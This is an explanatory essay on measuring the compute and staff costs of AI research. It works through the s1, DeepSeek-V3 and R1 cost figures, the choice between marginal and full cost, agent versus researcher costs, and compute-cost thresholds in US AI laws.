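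The 7 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to train the model the team started from or to prepare its training data. The team took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained and released, and continued its training on 1,000 questions with worked answers. Google's Gemini model had generated the answers for a pool of 59,000 questions. To choose the 1,000, the team ran two Qwen models on the pool, used Anthropic's Claude to grade their attempts and dropped the questions that either model could solve.

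They also leave out the team's other experiments. To check that 1,000 questions were enough, the researchers trained a model on all 59,000, which took 394 GPU-hours. Including that run alone raises the multiplier to 57, although the two runs together cost only about $800. When the final run is this small, the number of hours is more informative than the multiplier.

Most of the model's ability came from Qwen. Qwen solved 27% of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition before the extra training and 50% after it. Making the model think for longer raised this to 57%. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that their 1,000 examples only activated the ability.

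The s1 figures don't include Alibaba's cost for training Qwen, the model s1 builds on, but Olmo 3 gives a sense of scale. The final runs for its 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million H100-hours, or about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. That is 160,000 times the compute of the s1 run. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 similarly builds on the company's earlier V3.

### When to count inherited work

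Whether Qwen's training belongs in the cost of s1 depends on the claim. A team that wants to repeat the experiment can download Qwen for free, so Qwen's training adds nothing to the team's bill. The training cost also doesn't affect a comparison between two ways of fine-tuning Qwen, because both start from the same model.

The compute used to train a borrowed model matters to a claim about what a reasoning model costs to create. Fine-tuning a free 32-billion-parameter model to reason costs $50, but it is false to say in general that a reasoning model costs $50. The simplest solution is to report the team's own compute and the inherited compute on separate lines, and to name the borrowed model if its cost is unknown.

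Adding up the costs of several models can count the same base model more than once. Olmo 3's large Think and Instruct models, for example, share a base.

| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | H100-hours in final runs |
|---|---|
| Shared base | 1,121,000 |
| Extra training for Think | 97,000 |
| Extra training for Instruct | 7,000 |
| Total that Ai2 used | 1,225,000 |

If Ai2 counted all of the base's hours toward each model, the two would appear to have used 2.35 million hours, almost twice the actual total. Splitting the base's hours equally would give Think about 657,000 hours and Instruct about 568,000. The split is arbitrary, but the two figures add up to the right total. The 7,000 hours are the correct figure for deciding whether to add the Instruct model once the base exists.

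Studies of the whole industry usually count each base model once. Cottier and colleagues left out fine-tuned versions of models they had already listed, and Denain and Wu counted the base model only once when a company had released both it and a fine-tuned version.

If a team buys data generated by another company's model, the payment belongs in the team's costs. Adding a share of the cost of training that model could count it twice, because the price, like any list price, may already cover some of it.

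### Where staff pay belongs

Researchers' pay should be listed separately from compute. Mixing it into the price of a GPU-hour would make a project with more researchers look as if it used more expensive machines. The full hourly price already includes the pay of the people who run the cluster, so their pay should not be counted again.

Suppose two researchers each spend half their time for six months on the running example. At $330,000 a year, the median in Cottier and colleagues' study, they cost $165,000. All 40,000 GPU-hours cost $59,600 at the busy-cluster price, so pay makes up almost three-quarters of the total. The development multiplier doesn't apply to their pay, since the six months already include the failed runs.

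Compute makes up a larger share of the cost of the largest models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost, or 19% to 33% if company shares are excluded. The estimate is rough, because they counted contributors listed in published papers and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model. Company accounts don't always show staff costs separately either, and Epoch AI could not isolate Anthropic's when it broke down spending at three AI companies.

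AI agents now do some of the work researchers used to do, and the agents' cost appears as compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed a finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The tokens these agents use are part of development compute, but a log of training jobs may not include them. A lab that hands a month of programming to agents will report lower spending on pay and higher spending on compute, so only the sum of the two shows whether the research became cheaper.

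## Checking a published figure: DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Perhaps the best-known cost figure in AI research is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, a language model it released in December 2024. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). Carew, Cooper and Banerjee report in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value* that investors feared a cheap Chinese model would threaten the companies leading the AI market.

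DeepSeek priced its GPU-hours fairly but counted only those of the final run, so the $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate of just that part of the cost.

### What DeepSeek counted

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours for three stages of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. They have the same computing power as H100s but slower links between chips.

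| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that the total covers only V3's official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to find out how much it contributes.

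DeepSeek priced its GPU-hours at a market rate of $2 each, not from a bill it paid. Data Center Dynamics reports that the company did not rent the servers, but Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* treats their ownership as unknown.

### Checking the hours

Outsiders can check the GPU-hours because DeepSeek published the model's size, how much text it was trained on and the number of chips. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10^24.

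Epoch AI checked the published figure against what the hardware could do. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about 55 days, so they must have run at about 23% of their peak speed. That is close to the 21% that Reflection AI reached with Beam. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training language models and gets a similar result, about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per hour.

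Neither check is conclusive. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

The published hours may also leave out lost time. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2,664,000 for 14.8 trillion tokens. This suggests the company calculated the hours from its training speed and the amount of text instead of reading them from a scheduler's log. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, but a run can still lose time while engineers replace failed hardware. If V3's run lost 17% of its allocated hours, as Beam's did, it took about 3.4 million GPU-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour.

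The same arithmetic gives a rough cost when a company doesn't publish its GPU-hours. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on V3's successor, gives the number of training tokens but no GPU-hours or dollar cost. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about three times as many operations as V3's. On the same chips at the same efficiency, that would take about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. V4 has a different design, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

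### Pricing the same hours in other ways

The table applies the prices from the 10,000 GPU-hour example to V3's GPU-hours. DeepSeek probably paid different prices for its chips and electricity, but the comparison shows roughly where $2 per GPU-hour falls relative to marginal and full cost.

| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.124 | $0.35 million |
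| Full cost, cluster always in use | $1.487 | $4.1 million |
| DeepSeek's assumed rental price | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| Full cost, cluster in use half the time | $2.85 | $7.9 million |
| Buying 2,048 GPUs with servers and network | $40,000 per GPU | $82 million |

The $2 rate equals the full cost per hour on a cluster that jobs occupy about 73% of the time, so it already covers a reasonable share of the cost of the machines and building, plus some idle time. Even if DeepSeek's cluster had been idle half the time, the full cost would have been only about 40% higher than the published figure.

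The hours that DeepSeek excluded matter much more. Interconnects estimates that the experiments for V3's pretraining probably used two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. If those hours come on top of the final run, the total is between $17 million and $28 million at $2 an hour. With a multiplier of 10, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, the total would be $56 million.

These totals are guesses, since DeepSeek has not published its job logs. The Interconnects estimate assumes DeepSeek worked as AI labs usually do, testing ideas in thousands of small runs before starting a large one. Its author, who works at Ai2, describes fine-tuning about 1,000 models to develop one recipe, Tülu 3. A count like DeepSeek's would include only one of those models.

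The $5.576 million also excludes the cost of developing an R1-series model that DeepSeek used in the last stage of V3's training, and it excludes staff pay. According to Interconnects, the V3 report has 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, almost twice the published compute cost.

### The $1.6 billion estimate

Four days after Nvidia's fall, SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total computing resources in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It believed the company had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and both use them for trading, research, training and serving customers.

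News outlets reported this estimate in different ways. TechSpot gave the $1.6 billion correctly but compared it with the $5.5 million for the training run. Deccan Herald gave $1.3 billion for the servers, under a headline that presented the sum as the cost of training DeepSeek's model.

The $1.6 billion is the price of a fleet that DeepSeek and High-Flyer can use for years. V3's final run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, or 0.6% of the GPU-hours available from 50,000 chips in one year. Comparing the two sums assigns to that run the cost of every other project on the machines, including High-Flyer's trading.

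The two figures are compatible. If the $944 million covers four years of operation, servers and operation together cost about $2.54 billion. The fleet offers 1.75 billion GPU-hours in that time, so each available hour costs about $1.45. At that price, V3's final run would have cost $4.0 million if the fleet was always busy and about $8.1 million if it was idle half the time. DeepSeek's $5.6 million lies between these two estimates.

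Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline figure wrong, and compare it to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. They are right that it leaves out research. But they also say it omits the cost of owning the hardware, and the rate of $2 an hour already covers most or all of that cost for the hours in the final run.

The figures from SemiAnalysis and Amodei are uncertain too. SemiAnalysis estimated the size of DeepSeek's fleet from outside the company. Amodei puts the cost of 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, but says the report that DeepSeek had that many may not be true.

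The fleet estimate is useful for comparing DeepSeek with other companies. Amodei guessed that the leading US AI companies had only two to three times as many chips, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs. Interconnects estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million.

### What the low figure did show

V3 was cheap to train for its quality. The clearest evidence is the number of GPU-hours, which doesn't depend on an assumed price. Interconnects compares V3 with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, yet V3 performed substantially better. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the hours that other developers reported.

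| Model | Reported GPU-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 30.8 million | H100 |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss universities) | About 6 million | H200 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | H800 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.1 million | H100 |

OpenAI, a US company, released gpt-oss about eight months after V3, and the model took fewer hours than V3 did. Because the models differ in size and quality, the table doesn't show which developer is more efficient.

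V3's savings came from engineering. Besides using a mixture-of-experts design, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Interconnects describes as nearly doubling a chip's useful capacity. DeepSeek also cut the time its chips spent waiting for one another, as Lyons (2025) explains in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*. For example, it sent each token's data to at most four servers, so most of the traffic used the fast links inside a server.

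Amodei accepts the $6 million but disputes that V3 was a break with the past. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, was trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, so a somewhat weaker model trained that much later could cost about eight times less and still be on trend. Amodei runs a competitor and gave no exact cost for Sonnet, so readers can't check the ratio. He does compare one training run with another, which many news reports did not.

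### What people wrongly concluded

Many readers concluded that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an academic paper, repeats that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models.

Lyons traces part of the error to vague American figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Amodei had used a similar figure for models of the time. Neither said whether the figure included failed runs, data or staff. Lyons also points out that a high figure helps an American company raise money and discourages competitors, while a low one helps a Chinese company with few chips recruit engineers who want to work on clever methods.

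If Altman's $100 million covered the whole development of GPT-4, the fair comparison is with the $17 million to $28 million estimated above, not with $5.6 million. V3 would still be cheaper, but by a factor of four to six instead of 18.

Another mistake was to treat the rental figure as a purchase price. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3 on $5.6 million "worth of processors". At $40,000 each, that would buy about 140 GPUs, which would have needed more than two years to train V3.

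Investors also inferred that AI companies would need fewer chips. Amodei expected them to need more, because companies tend to spend the savings on training better models. Fortune reports that technology stocks lost $1 trillion at one point but eventually recovered. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, the market's response was subdued, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model fails to spark market rally* (2026).

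### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek published R1's cost in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The figure is again based on H800s at $2 an hour.

| Work | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an earlier version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

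The GPU-hours are consistent with the rest of the paper. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which gives roughly 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours.

The $294,000 is the cost of turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. A CTV News headline presented it as the cost of training DeepSeek's "hit AI model". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that it is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Before rounding, the two published figures total about $5.9 million, and R1's own training is 5% of that.

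The total also leaves out experiments. DeepSeek first tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, but does not report the hours or cost of that work.

Before DeepSeek published these hours, Patel and colleagues had suggested that it was keeping them secret because they would reveal how many GPUs it had. The final runs needed only 512 chips, but that is little evidence of how many the experiments used.

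Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the same training, more than three times the published figure. It guessed from earlier DeepSeek work that the model generated about 65,000 answers in each step of reinforcement learning, and warned that this number was its largest uncertainty. DeepSeek's paper gives 512. An error that size would normally make the estimate about a hundred times too high, so the chips probably did far less computation per hour than Epoch AI assumed. DeepSeek's published hours are particularly useful because the cost of reinforcement learning is hard to estimate from outside.

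### A checklist for any published cost

1. Hours: find the number of GPU-hours and check the units. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automatically checking research reports, includes a statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours, a thousand times too many. A human reviewer accepted it. The automated checker caught the error, but wrongly claimed that DeepSeek's report did not give the $5.6 million. Next, find out whether the hours are those the chips worked or those the team held them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) counts 2,020 GPU-hours of work, or $4,040 at $2 an hour, on a server where about three of the eight GPUs were busy on average. Counting all eight GPUs for the whole period would raise the cost to about $11,400.

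2. Chip: find the exact model. Amodei at first said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, then corrected this because the reported fleet also included H800s and H20s. The H20 is less efficient for training, so an hour on one is worth less than an hour on an H100.

3. Price basis: look for the words "rental", "purchase" or "electricity", then divide the dollars by the hours. Jacobs, in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, reports that the training took 80 hours on 512 chips. That implies $7.18 per GPU-hour, more than three times the price DeepSeek used. The 80 hours belong only to the last stage, which cost $82,000.

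4. Exclusions: look for a sentence like DeepSeek's about earlier research. If there isn't one, assume that the figure covers only the final run and try several development multipliers. Failed runs can be large. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites Chinese press reports of a serious training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025, and thinks a failed run probably delayed V4 by months. A cost for V4's final run would leave out that failure.

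5. Starting model: check whether training began from scratch or from an existing model, whose cost belongs on a separate line.

6. Comparison: compare a run with a run and a company with a company. R1's 147,000 hours should be set beside the training of another reasoning model that also started from an existing one. MiniMax's M1 is a good match, because its developers reported the reinforcement learning separately, at about 258,000 H800-hours and $0.53 million. On that basis R1 took a little over half as many GPU-hours.

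## How the choice of cost changes which research looks cheap

Even when two published figures cover the same items, which experiment is cheaper can depend on whether both figures are marginal or full costs. One experiment may use less electricity while the other runs on machines that are worth less.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a lab can test the same idea in two ways. Experiment A takes 30,000 GPU-hours on old chips, which each draw 0.8 kW and have a capital charge of $0.30 an hour. Experiment B, the running example, takes 10,000 GPU-hours on new chips, which each draw 1.3 kW and have a capital charge of $1.36 an hour. The electricity price and PUE are the same for both.

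| | Experiment A (old chips) | Experiment B (new chips) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity | $2,300 | $1,200 |
| Capital | $9,000 | $13,600 |
| Full cost, cluster always in use | $11,300 | $14,900 |
| Full cost, cluster in use half the time | $20,300 | $28,500 |

If only electricity counts, B costs about half as much as A, because its new chips do three times as much work per hour for about 1.6 times the power. At full cost, A is about a quarter cheaper. Its old chips need three times as many hours, but each hour carries less than a quarter of the capital charge.

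The new chip is cheaper when its speed advantage is larger than the ratio of the two hourly prices. On electricity alone, an hour costs 12.4 cents on the new chip and 7.6 cents on the old one, so the new chip has to be more than 1.6 times as fast. At full cost on a busy cluster, an hour costs $1.49 on the new chip and 38 cents on the old one, so it has to be more than 4.0 times as fast. For any job on which the new chip is between 1.6 and 4.0 times as fast, it is cheaper on electricity alone but more expensive at full cost. Higher electricity prices narrow this range. Above about 37 cents per kilowatt-hour, over four times the price in the example, B would be cheaper by both measures.

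The result also depends on how the lab values its old chips. The $0.30 is based on what they are worth now. If they also cost $40,000 each, including servers and network, and the lab still charges the same yearly amount as when they were new, the capital cost is $1.36 per chip-hour. A then costs $43,200, and B is cheaper by either measure.

If both kinds of chip are idle, a lab should run B, which saves about $1,000 in electricity. If both are fully booked, it should usually run A, because B uses time on the new chips, which other teams probably want more than the old ones.

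Leaving out earlier runs can reverse a ranking too. Suppose method C needs a final run of 10,000 GPU-hours after a 30,000-hour search for good settings, while method D needs a final run of 20,000 hours but works on the first attempt with standard settings. C looks half as expensive as D if a paper reports only final runs, but it is twice as expensive when every run is counted. Changing the price of a GPU-hour can't correct this. Methods that need a lot of tuning will tend to look cheap wherever papers report only the final run.

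### Who can afford to do the research

A company that reports a low marginal cost for an experiment shows that the experiment was cheap for a company with idle machines. The series that ended with the running example used 40,000 GPU-hours in total, and other groups would pay very different amounts for the same compute.

| Who does the work | Cost of 40,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| A company with idle machines | $4,800 |
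| A company that gives up customers paying $2 an hour | $80,000 |
| A group that rents H100s at the one-year contract price of March 2026 | $94,000 |
| A group that rents H100s on demand from Google Cloud | $442,400 |
| A group that buys 64 GPUs with servers and network | $2.56 million up front |

The group that buys its own chips could finish in 26 days and then use the chips for other work, so most of the $2.56 million isn't a cost of this project. But the group needs the full amount before it can start. The contract price may also be unavailable, since few providers would sell so little time at the rate for a year's commitment.

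A funder that wants ten university groups to do work like this could badly underbudget by using the company's cost of $4,800 for each. It would set aside $48,000, but renting the machines at the contract price would cost $940,000.

The available evidence from universities suggests that capacity is as much of a problem as price. The 40,000-hour series would have taken about 5% of the 810,100 GPU-hours that the University of Chicago's cluster delivered to all its users. Developing the Olmo 3 models took 8.34 million H100-hours, about ten times the cluster's total, and the final run of DeepSeek-V3 alone took more than three times that total.

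Researchers with free access also spend time waiting. On the Princeton cluster, jobs that needed more than one chip waited a median of two days. A team running 20 such experiments, each depending on the last, would spend about 40 days in the queue. A company with idle machines could start each run immediately. Both universities are American and well equipped, so conditions elsewhere may be worse, and neither figure includes projects that researchers abandoned because they couldn't get the chips.

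The barrier is much lower for research that starts from a free model. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, puts the compute cost of training a model from scratch at around $10 million and of fine-tuning one at around $10,000. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but a thousandfold difference matters more than any choice of hourly price. A university group can study fine-tuning on an ordinary grant, but it needs a partner that owns a cluster to study how to pretrain large models.

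The same draft prices the training of DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to V3, at $12 million for about 3 million H800-hours. That is $4 an hour, twice the rate DeepSeek used for V3. Electricity for those hours would cost about $360,000 at the running example's price, so an outsider's estimate could be 33 times the company's marginal cost and both figures could be correct.

### Whether AI agents are cheaper than researchers

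As AI agents take over more research tasks, people increasingly compare the cost of an agent's work with a researcher's pay. The comparison is fair only if they calculate both costs the same way.

Suppose a task would take a researcher four weeks. At $330,000 a year, the median pay in Cottier and colleagues' study, that costs $25,400. A group of agents can also do the task. Each attempt takes 4,000 GPU-hours of running the model, which would cost a customer $20,000, and the agents succeed on the third attempt. A researcher also spends a week setting up the task for them and checking the result.

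| What the agents' cost includes | Agents' cost | Researcher's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the successful attempt | $500 | $25,400 |
| Full cost of the machines for that attempt | $5,900 | $25,400 |
| Full cost of all three attempts | $17,800 | $25,400 |
| All three attempts and a week of a researcher's time | $24,200 | $25,400 |
| The same, with the attempts at list price | $66,300 | $25,400 |

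The agents appear to cost one-fiftieth as much as the researcher in the first row and 2.6 times as much in the last. The fourth row applies to a company that runs its own model on a busy cluster, and the last row applies to a customer.

The first row compares the agents' marginal cost with the researcher's full cost. A salaried researcher is like a chip the lab has already bought, because the lab pays the salary this month whatever task it assigns. If the researcher has a free week, using it has a marginal cost close to zero, which is less than the agents' electricity. If the researcher is busy, the marginal cost is the value of the work that has to wait. A lab that prices its agents at the cost of electricity should therefore price its researchers at marginal cost too. A lab planning next year's budget should use full cost for both, because it can still decide how many people to hire and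 how many chips to order.

The comparison should also count failures for both the agents and the researcher. If the researcher would succeed in only one of two attempts, the human cost doubles to $50,800. The cost of experiments cancels out if the agents and the researcher would run the same ones, but the agents may run more, since they can launch dozens of runs in the time a person takes to plan one. If the agents used 40,000 GPU-hours of experiments where the researcher would have used 10,000, the difference would add $44,600 to the agents' cost at the busy-cluster price, more than all their other costs combined.

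Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme used about $100,000 of compute at list price and a week of one researcher's time, which cost about $6,300 at $330,000 a year. A customer repeating the project would save money only if unaided researchers needed more than about 17 weeks of paid work to find the attack.

| Basis for the agents' work on HAWK | Compute plus a researcher's week | Equivalent researcher time |
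|---|---|---|
| List price | $106,300 | 17 weeks |
| Estimated cost of compute to Anthropic | $54,300 | 9 weeks |
| Electricity on idle machines, assumed to be $4,000 | $10,300 | Under 2 weeks |

The equivalent time also depends on how much the researcher is paid. At a university where a researcher costs $100,000 a year, $106,300 would pay for more than a year of work. Agents with the same list price can therefore be cheap for a company and expensive for a university department. The table leaves out the cost of training the model, which a company should include if it is comparing a whole programme of AI research with hiring more people.

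Agents may also deliver the result sooner. If an earlier result is worth money to the lab, that value belongs in the comparison as a benefit, separate from the cost.

### Which models a law covers

Some lawmakers have tried to use training cost to single out the most powerful AI models. If a bill covers models that cost more than $100 million to train, a developer can't tell whether its model is covered without knowing which GPU-hours to count and at what price.

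SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, priced training compute at the average market price of cloud compute when training began. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at that price (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies). It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

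New York's legislature used a similar test in the first version of its RAISE Act, passed in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run, calculated from "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from these (trained to imitate them) if the compute cost more than $5 million. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

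Both bills used cloud prices, so a company that owned its cluster faced the same test as one that rented and couldn't avoid it by counting only the cost of electricity. But cloud prices vary so much that the result of the test was still uncertain.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 45 million GPU-hours, about twice as much computation per hour as DeepSeek got with V3. The model passes the operations test, but whether it passes the $100 million test depends on the price per GPU-hour.

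| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.12 | $5.6 million | No |
| Full cost, cluster always in use | $1.49 | $67 million | No |
| One-year H100 contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $77 million | No |
| One-year H100 contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $106 million | Yes |
| Full cost, cluster in use half the time | $2.85 | $128 million | Yes |
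| Google Cloud's on-demand H100 price | $11.06 | $498 million | Yes |

The cost reaches $100 million at $2.22 an hour. If the developer used contract prices, the law would have covered the model with training starting in March 2026, but not with the same run starting in October 2025.

The word "published" in New York's bill could matter even more than the date. Published prices are mostly on-demand prices, so developers would have been more likely to use the higher figures. California's bill referred only to average market prices, which could include private contracts. Both bills let developers make the assessment themselves, as long as it was reasonable.

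The same problem affects the $5 million test for distilled models. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. A model distilled from a covered model using the same number of GPU-hours would cost $4.7 million at the October 2025 price and $6.6 million at the March 2026 price.

New York's definition also left out earlier experiments. Including them at Olmo 3's development multiplier of 5.6 would raise the company's full cost for the 45-million-hour model from $67 million to about $375 million. A law that counted development compute would cover this model at any realistic price for machine time, but the company would have to record which jobs belonged to which model.

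### Why the enacted laws count operations

New York later dropped the dollar test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

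California had already taken this approach in SB 53, the law that followed the vetoed bill. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and counts later modifications to the model as well as the original training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois passed a law with the same operations and revenue tests.

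Under these laws, the 45-million-hour model is a frontier model whatever a GPU-hour costs. Its developer can estimate the number of operations used in training from the size of the model and the amount of training data, as outsiders did for DeepSeek-V3.

Falling compute prices also affect the two kinds of test in opposite ways. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year. At that rate, the run that costs $106 million today would cost about $40 million in three years, and a law with a $100 million test would no longer cover it. SB 1047 would have widened the gap between the run's cost and the limit by raising its dollar limits with inflation. A fixed operations test covers more models as computation gets cheaper. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful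 of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the few most advanced models may eventually have to raise the operations threshold.

When counting a model's operations, New York's amended act includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A company that spends $50,000 fine-tuning another developer's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

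A federal bill returns to thresholds in dollars but avoids pricing GPU-hours. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* puts the heavier duties on frontier developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue. A higher tier starts at $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. The bill counts money paid or incurred "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized".

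The bill's wording determines which cost counts toward the $1 billion line. Suppose a developer buys $1.5 billion of machines and uses them only for AI development. If that cost is spread evenly over a five-year life, three years of depreciation come to $900 million, which is below the line. The bill counts the whole $1.5 billion, so the developer is above it.

The bill counts only spending "attributable to" AI development, but it doesn't settle how to divide the cost of machines with several uses. Suppose a developer spends $2.2 billion on a cluster that is used for development 40% of the time, serves customers 40% of the time and stands idle for the rest. If only the hours used for development count, the developer has spent $880 million on development. If it divides the idle time equally between the two uses, it has spent $1.1 billion, which is over the bill's threshold.

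Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December 2026. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the states' operations tests could remain in force even if one passed.

### The case for still reporting marginal cost

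Many of the errors described in this section come from using marginal cost where full cost belongs. The opposite error is also common and can stop useful work.

An experiment's full cost is highest on an almost empty cluster, where its marginal cost is lowest. The table shows the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment on clusters that allocate different shares of their hours to jobs.

| Share of hours allocated | Full cost | Marginal cost on idle machines |
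|---|---|---|
| 90% | $16,400 | $1,200 |
| 50% | $28,500 | $1,200 |
| 30% | $46,700 | $1,200 |
| 10% | $137,500 | $1,200 |

A manager who compares the value of each experiment with its full cost will reject more work as the cluster empties, which empties it further. At 10% use, the manager would reject an experiment worth $100,000 and save only $1,200 of electricity.

Useful but unexciting work is most at risk of being refused when it is priced at full cost. Suppose a team wants to repeat its experiment four times from different random starting points, to check that the result wasn't luck. The repeats take 40,000 GPU-hours. On a cluster in use half the time, their full cost is $114,000, which could easily seem too much for checking a finished result. But if the repeats would run on idle machines, refusing them saves the lab only $4,800 and leaves the result less certain.

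Marginal cost is also easier to check. A meter or power sensor measures electricity use, and the price of electricity is on a bill. Full cost depends on judgements about the life of the equipment, the discount rate and future use.

The same electricity figure can be used to estimate emissions. The experiment uses about 14,800 kilowatt-hours, which would release about 2.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide at California's average of 0.198 kg per kilowatt-hour. The $14,900 figure alone isn't enough to make this estimate.

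The marginal cost of an experiment is low only while machines are idle, so researchers who report it should also give the full cost and say whether the machines were idle.

### A model for reporting both

The Boettiger Lab in Berkeley, California, already reports its language models in this way, though it measures carbon instead of money. The lab runs several models on its own machines and publishes a dashboard with two figures for each. The "all-in" figure counts all the electricity the GPUs use while the model is loaded, including time spent waiting for requests. The "working" figure, which the lab describes as the marginal cost, counts only the electricity used in minutes when the model handles more than five tokens a second. The lab divides both by the same number of tokens, so the difference between them is the amount that idle time adds.

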